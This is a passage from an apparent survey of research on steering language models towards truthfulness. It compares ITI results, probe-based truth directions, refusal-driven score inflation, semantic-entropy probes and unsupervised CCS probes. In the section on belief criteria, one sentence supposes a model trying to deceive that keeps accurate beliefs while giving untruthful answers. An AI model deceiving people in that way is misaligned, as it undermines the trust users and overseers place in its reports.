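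Cheng et al. and Zhan et al. were also promoting alternatives to ITI, so rivalry alone can't explain the conflict. All three groups tested ITI on TruthfulQA with the same model, Llama-2-7B-Chat. MC1 in the table is the share of questions on which the model gives the best true answer a higher probability than any other option.

| Study | Truthful free answers | MC1 |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 49.4% → 48.2% | 32.0% → 30.8% |
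| Cheng and colleagues | 66.8% → 94.5% | 33.4% → 38.3% |
| Zhan and colleagues | 33.3% → 54.6% | 28.5% → 32.8% |

The three groups used different graders for the free answers, so their scores aren't comparable, but the changes in score are still informative. The version of ITI that Wang and colleagues used gave no benefit even on the dataset it learned from, and it lowered truthfulness on TruthfulQA in three of the other five models they tested. Its failure on new datasets is therefore stronger evidence about that version than about what ITI can do.

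A poorly chosen steering strength can lower a model's score instead of raising it. Zhan and colleagues tried a range of strengths on Llama-2-7B-Chat, whose MC1 score without steering was 28.5%. ITI raised the score to 35.2% at a strength of 10, but lowered it to 26.1% at 20 and 21.9% at 30. Steering every head instead of 48 lowered the score to 17.8%. The range of strengths that work is narrow, and there is little reason to expect it to be the same for every model or dataset.

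#### Differences between models

The multiple-choice gains were measured on LLaMA-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat, while the losses in free answers were measured on the newer Llama 3. Zhan and colleagues found that ITI also does badly on some other newer models. It lowered MC1 on TruthfulQA from 40.2% to 24.5% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 38.6% to 36.7% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, although MC2 rose slightly for the Llama model.

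They suspect that grouped-query attention is the cause. In this design, several heads share part of the computation that determines what they read from earlier tokens. This sharing could make individual heads harder to steer, but the other results don't fit that explanation well. In Wang and colleagues' TruthfulQA tests, ITI improved Llama 3 and Gemma 2, which both use grouped-query attention, but made the two Llama-2 models, which don't, less truthful. For the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the margins that Cheng and colleagues report imply that ITI raised MC1 by about one point, while Zhan and colleagues found a drop of nearly nine.

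The choice of heads seems more important. Zhan and colleagues still used mean-difference directions, but they chose different heads and steered the more relevant ones more strongly, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved to 44.4%. So steering can raise this model's TruthfulQA score, but ITI's linear probes selected the wrong heads.

#### A push towards denial

The wording of TruthfulQA's answers may also contribute. Namjoo and colleagues found that its true answers are much more likely to open with a negation, so a direction learned from them could make the model more likely to deny whatever a question assumes. This would help with questions about superstitions but hurt on trivia, where the right answer is usually a name or a date.

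TruthFlow's sample answers to TruthfulQA questions show what such a push might look like. Wang and colleagues give seven additional examples, and in five of them the answer denies something, as in "There are no specific effects of red shoes". These are selected examples from a different method, so they don't show that ITI has the same effect. An easy way to check would be to count how often ITI's answers to trivia questions begin with a denial.

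Tuning is the best supported of these explanations, because three groups got such different results from the same method on the same model and benchmark. Format and grading probably also contribute to the differences. Running one version of ITI on one model, with the same Natural Questions items in both formats, would show how much they contribute.

### A good detector can be a poor lever

ITI chooses attention heads by how well probes on them detect truth. This assumes that the heads where truth is easiest to detect are also good places to steer the model. Experiments that measure detection and steering separately suggest that success at one only weakly predicts success at the other.

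Marks and Tegmark tested whether adding a truth direction makes a model treat false statements as true. They gave Llama-2 two Spanish translations labelled "TRUE" or "FALSE", then a third to label, and added the direction to the model's activations at the end of the third statement. They scaled each direction so that adding it once moved the probe's output from its value for the average false statement to its value for the average true one. This shift is much smaller than ITI's.

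They measured the effect as a fraction of the normal difference between true and false statements:

effect = (D_steered − D_false) / (D_true − D_false).

D is the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". Suppose D is −0.6 for false statements and +0.6 for true ones. If steering raises D for false statements to +0.3, the effect is the 0.9 increase divided by the original gap of 1.2, or 0.75. An effect of 0 means that steering left D unchanged, and 1 means that the model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it does true ones. The reverse test subtracts the direction when the model processes true statements. The table gives results for the 13B model.

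| Training data | Method | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and negated cities | Mean difference | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Cities and negated cities | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Larger than | Mean difference | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Larger than and smaller than | Mean difference | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Mean difference | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 |

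Directions learned from statements about cities can therefore steer judgements about Spanish vocabulary. But more accurate probes did not always steer better. Logistic regression classified the translations about as accurately as the mean difference, yet its direction had a much smaller effect. Adding "smaller than" statements to the training data made the probes more accurate on translations but the mean-difference direction worse for steering. Marks and Tegmark couldn't explain this.

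The result for likely text is the hardest to reconcile with treating steering as evidence about truth. The training text makes no factual claims, and probes trained on it classify true and false statements poorly overall. Yet its mean-difference direction turned false judgements into true ones nearly as well as some of the truth directions did. Likely translations are nearly always true, so the model may have used likelihood to label them. Repeating the experiment on negated translations, where true statements tend to be unlikely, would help separate truth from likelihood. In the 70B model, the likely-text direction was much less effective than the direction from cities and negated cities at turning true judgements into false ones, with an effect of 0.27 compared with 0.95.

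#### General and specific directions

Ying and colleagues found the opposite combination, a direction that detects truth widely but steers badly. They used Llama-3.1-8B and questions from SimpleQA Verified. For each question, they took the right answer a⁺ and a wrong answer a⁻ of the same type from another question, such as one person's name for another's. They then measured how steering changed

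log P(a⁺) − log P(a⁻).

Repeatedly finding a truth direction and removing it produced one general direction, trained on all the domains together, and 14 specific ones.

On average, the specific directions raised the log-probability difference by 0.05, which makes the right answer about 5% more probable relative to the wrong one. The general direction lowered it by 0.07. The effects were largest in the tenth of questions where the model already favoured the right answer most strongly. There, the specific directions raised the difference by about 0.10 and the general one lowered it by about 0.11. In the bottom tenth, where the model tended to favour the wrong answer, steering had almost no effect.

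Even the better directions mostly strengthened preferences the model already had. Ying and colleagues accept that the effects are modest and don't reliably change which answer the model prefers. This fits the expectation that steering can't supply a fact the model hasn't learned.

The size of the effect is also weak evidence of what the model would write. The specific directions worked mainly by making the wrong answer less likely, without making the right one more likely. But that wrong answer came from an unrelated question, so it is probably not the mistake the model would make. Suppose the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.02, its most likely wrong answer 0.30, and the answer from the unrelated question 0.0001. Lowering that last probability by 10% improves the measured difference by about 0.1, but the model would still write its most likely wrong answer.

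Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a combination of specific directions, and that only the specific ones affect what the model says. A combination can detect truth well in every domain, as in the ten-domain example, but steering along it moves every component at once, including any that are irrelevant to the question or push the answer the wrong way.

This probably happened here, because the general direction was partly trained on sycophancy, and the sycophancy direction on its own hurt even more than the general one. Most of the specific directions came from datasets of plain facts, which are much closer to SimpleQA. The experiment therefore doesn't show that general directions are inherently bad for steering. A general direction trained without sycophancy might do better, and a comparison with random directions would show whether an effect as small as 0.05 is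 related to truth at all.

### Steering towards a supplied text

Steering for faithfulness rather than factual truth should make a model follow a passage even when the passage is wrong. Zhan and colleagues steered Llama-3-8B on NQSwap, a dataset of questions whose passages contradict the answer the model has learned. Steering towards the passage raised the share of answers that matched it from 42.7% to 80.2%. Steering towards the model's learned answers raised the share that matched those from 26.6% to 49.3%. A researcher could call either intervention an improvement in truthfulness, depending on how answers are labelled.

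In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) tested what else changes when a model becomes more faithful to a passage it is given. Their positive examples paired an altered passage with that passage's answer, and their negative examples paired it with the original answer. They also added positive examples without a passage, in which the model gave the original answer, so that steering wouldn't stop the model from using its own knowledge.

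In one example, the question is who won the 1994 NCAA basketball championship. The original answer is Arkansas, and the altered passage has Duke instead. For another test, Goyal and Daumé wrote distracting passages on the same subject that don't answer the question, such as one about Kentucky winning in 1996. For these passages, they counted only the original answer as correct. The table shows accuracy before and after steering with the mean-difference direction.

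| Model | Altered passage | No passage | Distracting passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35% → 52% | 49% → 48% | 46% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55% → 80% | 42% → 40% | 25% → 4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52% → 62% | 32% → 27% | 22% → 4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 55% → 69% | 18% → 20% | 14% → 1% |

Steering made all four models more faithful to the altered passage and mostly preserved their accuracy without a passage. But accuracy fell sharply when the passage was irrelevant. The four other steering methods tested also reduced accuracy with irrelevant passages, by 10 to 25 points across the models.

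This may be because every passage in the training examples contains an answer to the question, so "use the passage when it answers the question" and "take an answer from the passage" fit the examples equally well. The examples without a passage don't distinguish these rules. Adding irrelevant passages, paired with the original answer, might do so, just as mixing datasets A and C removed hedging from the direction in the two-coordinate example.

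Goyal and Daumé conclude that steering makes models more likely to use misleading text. This is probably right, but they can't confirm it with their scoring, which counts any answer other than the original one as a failure. A model that replied "Kentucky" and one that replied that the passage doesn't give the 1994 winner would both be marked wrong. The second reply would be correct in many faithfulness datasets, so some of the drop could come from models becoming more faithful rather than more easily misled.

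## Hedging and refusal as a source of higher truthfulness scores

TruthfulQA counts "I have no comment" as truthful, so a steered model can raise its truthfulness score just by declining more questions. Whether this is an improvement depends on which questions it declines and how much harm a wrong answer would do.

### Declining at random and declining selectively

Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions right and 60 wrong, and steering then makes it decline 50 of the 100. If it declines at random, it loses about 20 right answers and 30 wrong ones. If it can partly detect its own errors, it might instead decline 45 questions it had got wrong and 5 it had got right. Steering doesn't correct any answers in either case. The table treats refusals as truthful but uninformative, and all other answers as informative.

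| | No steering | 50 declined at random | 45 wrong and 5 right declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 40 | 20 | 35 |
| Wrong answers | 60 | 30 | 15 |
| Truthful | 40% | 70% | 85% |
| Informative | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Truthfulness × informativeness | 40% | 35% | 42.5% |
| Both truthful and informative | 40% | 20% | 35% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | 40% | 40% | 70% |
| Calibration error | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

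Random refusals raise truthfulness by 30 points while halving the number of right answers. The product of truthfulness and informativeness reflects the loss, falling from 40% to 35%. But selective refusals raise the product to 42.5%, even though the model still gives fewer right answers than before. The product is misleading because it treats truthfulness and informativeness as independent, when every uninformative answer counts as truthful. With selective refusals, only 35% of answers are both truthful and informative. This joint share, which Lin and colleagues reported for their models, falls with both kinds of refusal.

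The last two rows measure whether the model claims more than it knows. Accuracy on attempted questions leaves out refusals. To find the calibration error, sort the answers into groups by stated confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

calibration error = Σ_b (n_b/N)·|accuracy_b − confidence_b|.

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. If we treat every plain answer as 100% confident, the unsteered model has one group with a gap of 1 − 0.4 = 0.60. Random refusals leave this gap unchanged, while selective refusals halve it.

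Selective refusals lower plain accuracy, because a refusal scores 0, just as a wrong answer does, and the model gives 5 fewer right answers. They count as an improvement under a calibration standard, because the model mostly stops asserting things it doesn't know. Under the scoring rule that Wei and colleagues describe, with a penalty of p for each wrong answer, the total is 40 − 60p without steering and 35 − 15p with selective refusals, so selective refusals raise the total when p is above 1/9. Random refusals give 20 − 30p, half the total without steering, so they help only if that total is negative, and then refusing every question would be better still.

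Accuracy on attempted questions and calibration error can also mislead when used alone. A model that answers only one question, correctly and with full confidence, scores perfectly on both. Both measures depend on the rule for labelling answers as correct. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a correct answer can fail an exact-match test because the list of accepted aliases is incomplete, which would make a well-calibrated model look overconfident.

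### Informativeness under inference-time intervention

Li and colleagues report truthfulness and the product of truthfulness and informativeness, so dividing the product by truthfulness gives informativeness. The last three columns of the table are in percentage points.

| Model | Informativeness | Rise in truthfulness | Rise in uninformative answers | Smallest possible rise in answers that are both truthful and informative |
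|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 97% → 89% | 17.5 | 7.9 | 6.1 |
| Alpaca | 99% → 98% | 33.9 | 1.6 | 31.6 |
| Vicuna | 93% → 84% | 33.0 | 9.1 | 16.5 |

If every additional uninformative answer, such as a refusal, replaced a false one, these answers would account for 28% of Vicuna's gain in truthfulness score and 45% of LLaMA-7B's, but only 5% of Alpaca's.

The last column gives the lowest possible share of answers that are both truthful and informative. After steering, 88.6% of Vicuna's answers are truthful and 83.5% are informative, so at least 88.6 + 83.5 − 100 = 72.1% must be both. Before steering, only 55.6% were truthful, so at most that many could have been both. By this comparison, all three models gave more answers that were both truthful and informative after steering, at least according to the automatic graders. When Li and colleagues checked LLaMA-7B's answers by hand, without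 knowing which came from the steered model, they found that the graders slightly overestimated truthfulness and underestimated informativeness.

This rules out refusal as the whole explanation, but not a push towards denial, because a denial can count as both truthful and informative.

Stronger steering makes refusals more common. Li and colleagues plotted truthfulness and the number of "I have no comment" answers against steering strength, and they describe a trade-off between truthfulness and helpfulness. As steering strength increases, the product of the two scores rises and then falls. They suggest a higher strength for users who are very worried about false answers.

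They also tried steering individual activations instead of whole attention heads. This made LLaMA-7B more truthful than the standard method did (55.3% compared with 45.1%) but less informative (71% compared with 94%). Some of the uninformative answers may have been garbled text instead of refusals, because this version also made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text.

### Newer papers that separate the two scores

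Zhan and colleagues asked OpenAI's gpt-5-mini to judge truthfulness and informativeness separately on TruthfulQA.

| Model | Steering | Truthful | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | None | 33.3% | 5.3% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | ITI | 54.6% | 6.2% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | ITI with REAL's choice of heads | 77.6% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | None | 76.1% | 22.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | ITI | 57.5% | 25.8% |
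| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | ITI with REAL's choice of heads | 80.6% | 39.8% |

Steering never lowers informativeness here, so these results show no sign of a trade-off. But the judge can't have used TruthfulQA's definition of "informative". Lin and colleagues count a plain false answer such as "10%" as highly informative, yet 67% of the unsteered Llama model's answers were rated untruthful and 95% uninformative, so at least 61% were both. The judge may have counted only correct information. If so, the rise in informativeness from 5% to 28% means the model gave more correct answers, but it doesn't show how often the model declined to answer.

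Zhu and Khalili (2026), in *WAQS*, compare five ways of steering Llama-2-7B, including their own, in which the direction varies with the model's current activations. They report truthfulness and the product of truthfulness and informativeness, so dividing the second by the first gives informativeness. With their method, 41.6% of the answers were truthful and 49% were informative. With a fixed direction from a linear probe, the figures were 38.1% and 35%, so most of the difference in the product comes from informativeness. The mean-difference direction did nearly as well as the new method, at 39.5% and 48%. The comparison doesn't include an unsteered model, so it can't show whether steering made the answers less informative.

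At the other extreme, *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) uses 100 TruthfulQA questions in a test where declining is always the correct response, because the model has no supporting text. The percentage correct is therefore the percentage of questions the model declines, and even a true answer counts as a hallucination.

### Why accuracy alone rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that most benchmarks have the opposite fault. These benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining. A model that guesses when unsure will therefore do better on them than an otherwise identical model that always says when it is unsure and never hallucinates. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3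 for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

Accuracy counts a refusal as an error, while TruthfulQA's truthfulness score gives it the same credit as a right answer. The two metrics can therefore rank models in opposite orders, as with Claude Opus 4 and o3 on SimpleQA. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports another wide gap in refusal rates on SimpleQA, with gpt-5-thinking-mini declining 52% of questions and o4-mini declining 1%.

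In a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala proposes penalising errors but not expressions of uncertainty, as the scoring rule from Wei and colleagues does. Partial credit for uncertainty may not be enough. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), the chat benchmark WildBench gives "I don't know" some credit, but less than it gives a fair answer with minor hallucinations.

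Kalai and colleagues also show why steering can't fix some errors. Divide all plausible outputs into a valid set V and an erroneous set E, and test how well a classifier can tell them apart when half the test examples are valid. A language model can act as the classifier if we call an output valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of erroneous outputs. They prove that

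err ≥ 2·err_class − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here err is how often the language model generates an error, err_class is how often the classifier is wrong, and δ measures a kind of miscalibration that should be small after training on ordinary text. A birthday that never appears in the training data has 364 wrong dates and one right one, so |V|/|E| is tiny. The classifier can do little better than guess, which makes err_class close to 1/2 and the lower bound on err close to 1. A model that always said "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but it would match its training text so badly that δ would be large.

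If a model has never learned a fact, the best available improvement is for it to abstain from answering. Bang and colleagues note that abstention prevents hallucinated content but doesn't add factual knowledge.

### Probes trained on semantic entropy

To decline selectively, a model or its operator needs a sign that an answer is likely to be wrong. One such sign is semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning when it answers the same question several times. Researchers typically sample about ten answers, group those that mean the same thing, and compute

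H = −Σ_k p_k log p_k,

where p_k is the share of answers in group k. If all ten answers agree, H is 0. If seven say one thing and three another, H is 0.61, and if all ten differ, it is 2.30.

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained linear probes to predict from a single answer's activations whether semantic entropy is high or low. The probes don't require sampling ten answers at test time, and training them requires no labels for which answers are true. On datasets seen in training, they detected wrong answers about as well as probes trained on correctness. On new datasets they did better, by 0.02 to 0.11 AUROC on average, depending on the model and answer length. Sampling ten answers still worked better than either kind of probe.

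Kossen and colleagues suggest that entropy transfers better because it is a property of the model, while correctness depends on outside labels. A correctness probe might learn which subjects the model is bad at in one dataset. They also tested adding a passage containing the answer to each TriviaQA question. Llama-2-7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The entropy probe's predictions fell too, although it had not been trained on questions with passages. But entropy probes can also learn shortcuts. Kossen and colleagues think the Llama-2-7B probe did well on biology questions partly by detecting yes-or-no questions, which allow fewer different answers.

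In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) later tested these probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and got less favourable results. They read the activations before the model began its answer.

| Dataset | Entropy from ten answers, AUROC | Entropy probe, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| NQ-Open | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| PopQA | 0.71 | 0.70 |

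On NQ-Open, a version of Natural Questions, the probe is barely better than chance. Ji and colleagues also counted refusals as non-hallucinations, so the scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) estimates semantic entropy with 41% fewer samples on average for the same performance, which weakens the main practical argument for the probes.

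Even perfectly measured entropy doesn't measure truth. When Ji and colleagues asked Llama to divide a third by a half, it consistently divided 3 by 0.5 and answered 6 instead of two-thirds, so the entropy was 0. Entropy was also 0 on a question about a children's television programme, which the model declined to answer all ten times. Entropy can also be high for reasons other than ignorance. *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (Abbasli, Toyoda and colleagues, 2025) attributes uncertainty on TruthfulQA mostly to missing knowledge, but uncertainty on TriviaQA largely to ambiguous questions and answers. An entropy threshold that works on one dataset may therefore mean something different on the other.

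### Steering expressed uncertainty

Ji and colleagues distinguish semantic entropy from verbal uncertainty, which is the doubt the model's words convey. They define verbal uncertainty as 1 minus the probability a listener would assign to the claim after hearing the answer, and use a larger Llama model to estimate it. "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth" has higher verbal uncertainty than "Bournemouth", whether or not Bournemouth is right.

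To find a direction for verbal uncertainty, they told each model to hedge when it was unsure, then selected the questions whose answers expressed the most and the least uncertainty. The direction is the difference between the two groups' mean activations at the end of each question. Adding it made the answers more hesitant and subtracting it made them more assertive. Directions from TriviaQA, NQ-Open and PopQA were very similar from the middle layers onwards.

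Their intervention uses this direction only for questions where a detector expects a hallucination. The steering strength for question x is

α(x) = clip(s(x) − v(x), 0, α_max),

where s is the semantic entropy rescaled to run from 0 to 1, v is the verbal uncertainty, and "clip" keeps the result between 0 and α_max. The model therefore gets a stronger push when its answers vary a lot but sound confident. The results below are averages over the three datasets. Accuracy on attempted questions follows from the other columns.

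| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy on attempted questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.5% → 46.4% | 32.4% → 25.7% | 19.1% → 27.9% | 60% → 64% |
| Mistral-7B | 45.3% → 43.4% | 46.9% → 35.4% | 7.8% → 21.2% | 49% → 55% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.7% → 34.9% | 48.1% → 43.1% | 16.2% → 22.1% | 43% → 45% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 64.1% → 62.9% | 29.7% → 27.0% | 6.1% → 10.1% | 68% → 70% |

All four models gave fewer right answers, but their refusals were clearly selective. Lost right answers account for 14–30% of the net increase in refusals, compared with the 43–68% expected if the models had refused at random. Mistral's results on PopQA closely match the second case in the worked example. Its refusals rose by 28.2 points, while wrong answers fell by 25.7 and right answers by 2.5. Under TruthfulQA's rule, its truthfulness would have risen from 41.8% to 67.5%.

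The models also hedged more in the answers they gave. In Llama-3.1-8B, average verbal uncertainty rose from 0.49 to 0.61 for wrong answers but only from 0.17 to 0.20 for right ones. This improves calibration, but it would slightly lower a score that counts only right answers.

Steering along random directions produces some of the same benefit. On TriviaQA, it reduced Llama-3.1-8B's confident wrong answers from 23.3% to 20.1%, and the uncertainty direction reduced them only slightly more, to 19.0%. The direction mattered more on NQ-Open, where the rate fell from 40.2% to 35.2% with random directions and to 26.2% with the uncertainty direction. The TriviaQA direction worked as well on NQ-Open as NQ-Open's own direction, and almost as well on PopQA as PopQA's own. This is good evidence that the direction transfers, though the steering strength still depended on uncertainty measured on the new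 questions.

Using probes to predict both kinds of uncertainty reduced the computation the method needed but made it less selective. On PopQA, confident wrong answers fell from 33.7% to 29.7%, compared with 21.6% without this change. Verbal uncertainty for right answers rose from 0.17 to 0.39.

### Whether truth and uncertainty share a direction

Indirect evidence mostly suggests that models represent uncertainty and truth along different directions. Ji and colleagues find their direction at the end of the question, before the model has answered, whereas a truth probe uses activations from the answer itself. Because the same question activations can precede a right or a wrong answer, they can indicate that the model is likely to be wrong but not whether a particular answer is true. Cho and colleagues' results also suggest that the two properties differ, since their truth probes did much better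 than uncertainty measures on TruthfulQA's misconceptions, which are widely repeated errors that a model might make with confidence.

Verbal uncertainty doesn't closely follow semantic entropy either. Before steering, their correlation in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.59 on TriviaQA but only 0.05 on PopQA. Some of the difference is an artefact, because the model consistently declined 31% of PopQA questions, and a consistent refusal has high verbal uncertainty but low entropy.

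Steering along the uncertainty direction reduces errors on new datasets without producing more right answers, so it would improve a truthfulness score that accepts refusals. Steering towards truth seems to have a worse effect on calibration. In Wang and colleagues' tests on three new datasets, ITI made Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers less informative. Assuming GPT-4 marked all the uninformative answers as untruthful, accuracy on the rest went from about 40% to 41% on HaluEval, from 66% to 64% on Natural Questions and from 74% to 73% on TriviaQA. The model answered less often but was no more reliable when it did answer, as if it had refused at random.

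This difference may come more from how the two methods apply their directions than from the directions themselves. ITI adds the same vector for every question, while Ji and colleagues steer only when the model seems less certain than it sounds. Adding the same vector every time could still have a selective effect if it changed only the answers to questions the model was already close to declining, but Wang and colleagues' figures show little sign of that.

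## What evidence would show that an intervention tracks truth

Steering can raise a truthfulness score by correcting the model's answers, making it decline more questions, or changing its wording. A higher score on one dataset doesn't show which of these happened. A convincing experiment could draw on the standards philosophers have proposed for saying that a model represents truth or holds a belief, and on the methods psychologists have long used to check what a test measures.

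### Why labelled statements can't isolate truth

After their probes failed on negated statements, Levinstein and Herrmann argued more generally against learning truth from labels. To train a probe, a researcher needs statements that the model could have learned and that people can label without dispute. This excludes "France is hexagonal", "We are morally responsible for our choices" and any scientific claim that experts may revise. Among the remaining statements, truth coincides almost perfectly with other properties, such as being commonly believed, easy to verify online or accepted by scientists. Careful selection can separate truth from some of these properties, but separating it from all of them would require statements that nobody can label with confidence.

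The argument is about what we can conclude from the data, so it doesn't show that any particular probe tracks the wrong property. Researchers can also separate truth from common belief by using questions about misconceptions, as TruthfulQA does. But TruthfulQA's true answers contain more negations than its false ones, so a probe could tell them apart partly by detecting negation.

Even a probe that is always right may not reveal what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann compare such a probe to a forecaster who predicts the opposite of whatever an uncle says about share prices, because the uncle is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle, but they aren't his beliefs, because he buys shares based on other predictions. Similarly, a probe can extract accurate information that the model never uses as a judgement about truth.

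Labels also reflect what people know, but the model may have learned something different or nothing about the subject. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, give the example of "The city of Bissau is in Congo". The statement is false, but a model that has never encountered Bissau has no basis for judging it, and a true-or-false probe must still label it one or the other. They therefore trained separate probes for true, false and neither, using statements about invented places as examples of "neither". Across 16 models, they found that the signals for truth and falsehood were not simply opposites and that "neither" had a distinct signal.

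The "neither" probes might partly detect unfamiliar names, since "Staakess" and "Marbate" look unlike real places. But if the model does represent "neither" separately from "true" and "false", steering activations away from "false" could move them towards "neither" instead of "true", which might make its answers more hedged without correcting them.

### Four criteria for a belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for calling an internal representation belief-like. A representation can meet each criterion to varying degrees.

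- Accuracy: the representation is mostly right on questions where we would expect the model to know the answer.
- Coherence: it is logically consistent, gives the same verdict when a sentence is rephrased, and works on combinations such as "A and B".
- Uniformity: the same method of reading it works across subjects. A direction that has to be reversed for some subjects would not count as uniform.
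- Use: the model relies on it, in the way one relies on a belief, when it produces text.

For the last criterion, they imagine a model advising someone who is going out in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers push the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, and the model then recommends the newspaper, this is evidence that it was using the representation. This test is more demanding than asking the model to label a statement true or false, because the fact has to affect a decision that doesn't mention truth.

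The criteria can come apart, as several directions described earlier show.

| Direction | Criterion it meets | Criterion it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Levinstein and Herrmann's probe trained on affirmative statements | Accuracy: about 82% on facts | Coherence: 37–41% on negated facts |
| Ying and colleagues' general direction | Uniformity: detects truth in all its training domains | Use: steering along it made right answers relatively less likely |
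| Marks and Tegmark's direction from likely text | Use: changes true-or-false judgements in Llama-2-13B | Accuracy: classifies statements poorly overall |

The entries under "use" are only partial evidence. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that nobody has a comprehensive test for use, because we don't know how a model combines its beliefs with whatever else affects its output. A model trying to deceive should also do better with accurate beliefs, but its answers would be less truthful.

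A representation of what most people think could come close to meeting all four criteria. It would be accurate on settled facts, fairly coherent and available for every subject, and using it would help a model trained to predict human text. The criteria can still rule out directions, but they are criteria for belief, and beliefs can be mistaken. An intervention meant to increase truth therefore also needs testing on questions where common belief is wrong.

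### Searching for truth without labels

If labels bring in a dataset's notion of truth, one solution is to do without them. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. For each yes-or-no question, they create two texts, x⁺ with the answer "Yes" and x⁻ with the answer "No". They then train a linear probe p, whose output lies between 0 and 1, to minimise the average of

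[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The first term is lowest when the two probabilities add up to 1. On its own, it would allow the probe to output 0.5 every time, so the second term pushes one of the two probabilities towards 0. Before training, Burns and colleagues subtract the average activation of the "Yes" texts from the activation of each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. This is meant to stop the probe from detecting which word comes last.

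Across ten datasets and five models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. Asking the models directly, with a correction for bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on labels got 83.7%. In another test, Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. For one model, UnifiedQA, the accuracy of direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. So CCS can find a useful signal that is less sensitive to misleading text than the model's own answers.

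However, its loss doesn't require this to be truth. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a probe can reach the minimum loss by tracking any yes-or-no feature of the questions. Let h be 1 for questions that have the feature and 0 for the rest, and let the probe output p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. The first term is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. The second is also 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0. The probe then sorts the questions by h, whatever feature h represents.

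The only requirement is that the probe's output flips between the two texts. Suppose each question is followed by a random word, either "Banana" or "Shed". One prompt contains the question "Are cats mammals?" followed by "Banana", and also mentions that a character called Alice thinks the answer is "No".

| What the probe detects | Output for "Yes" | Output for "No" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it always outputs 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
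| The answer is true | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The answer is "Yes" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The word is "Banana" | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| "Yes" with "Banana", or "No" with "Shed" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The answer agrees with Alice | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A probe that detects only "Banana" has a high loss because its output doesn't flip between the "Yes" and "No" versions of a question. A probe that detects a combination of the random word and the answer avoids this because its output does flip. If each word follows half the questions, the combined feature averages 0.5 in both the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts, so subtracting each set's average doesn't remove it.

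More elaborate consistency rules would not solve the problem. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that the probability that a statement is "true and commonly believed" and the probability that it is "false or not commonly believed" also add up to 1. Their CCS probes on LLaMA-30B reached a loss of 0.003 at one layer but were only 57% accurate. The probe at that layer averaged 0.99 for affirmative statements and 0.01 for negated ones, so it had mainly learned to detect negation despite the subtraction.

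#### Bananas, sheds and Alice's opinion

The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training finds them or that a linear probe can express them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested whether CCS could classify film reviews as positive or negative from the activations of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. They also tested two simpler methods, which look for the largest differences or clusters in the activations. When they added "Banana" or "Shed" to the prompts at random, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50% for all three methods. The simpler methods sorted the reviews by the random word instead. Many of the CCS probes did too, some of them perfectly.

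Next they replaced the random word with Alice's opinion of the review. All three methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a subtler version, the prompt explained that Alice dislikes capitalism and always gives wrong answers about companies. Almost half of the CCS probes predicted Alice's answers about companies. These probes differed from the other CCS probes only in their random starting weights. The two simpler methods mostly classified the companies correctly.

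Farquhar and colleagues note that a probe in the opinion experiment may detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" appears twice, rather than represent Alice's beliefs. Either way, it hasn't found the model's own view of the review. Probes trained on labels worked well in all these experiments, so the activations still contained the right answer.

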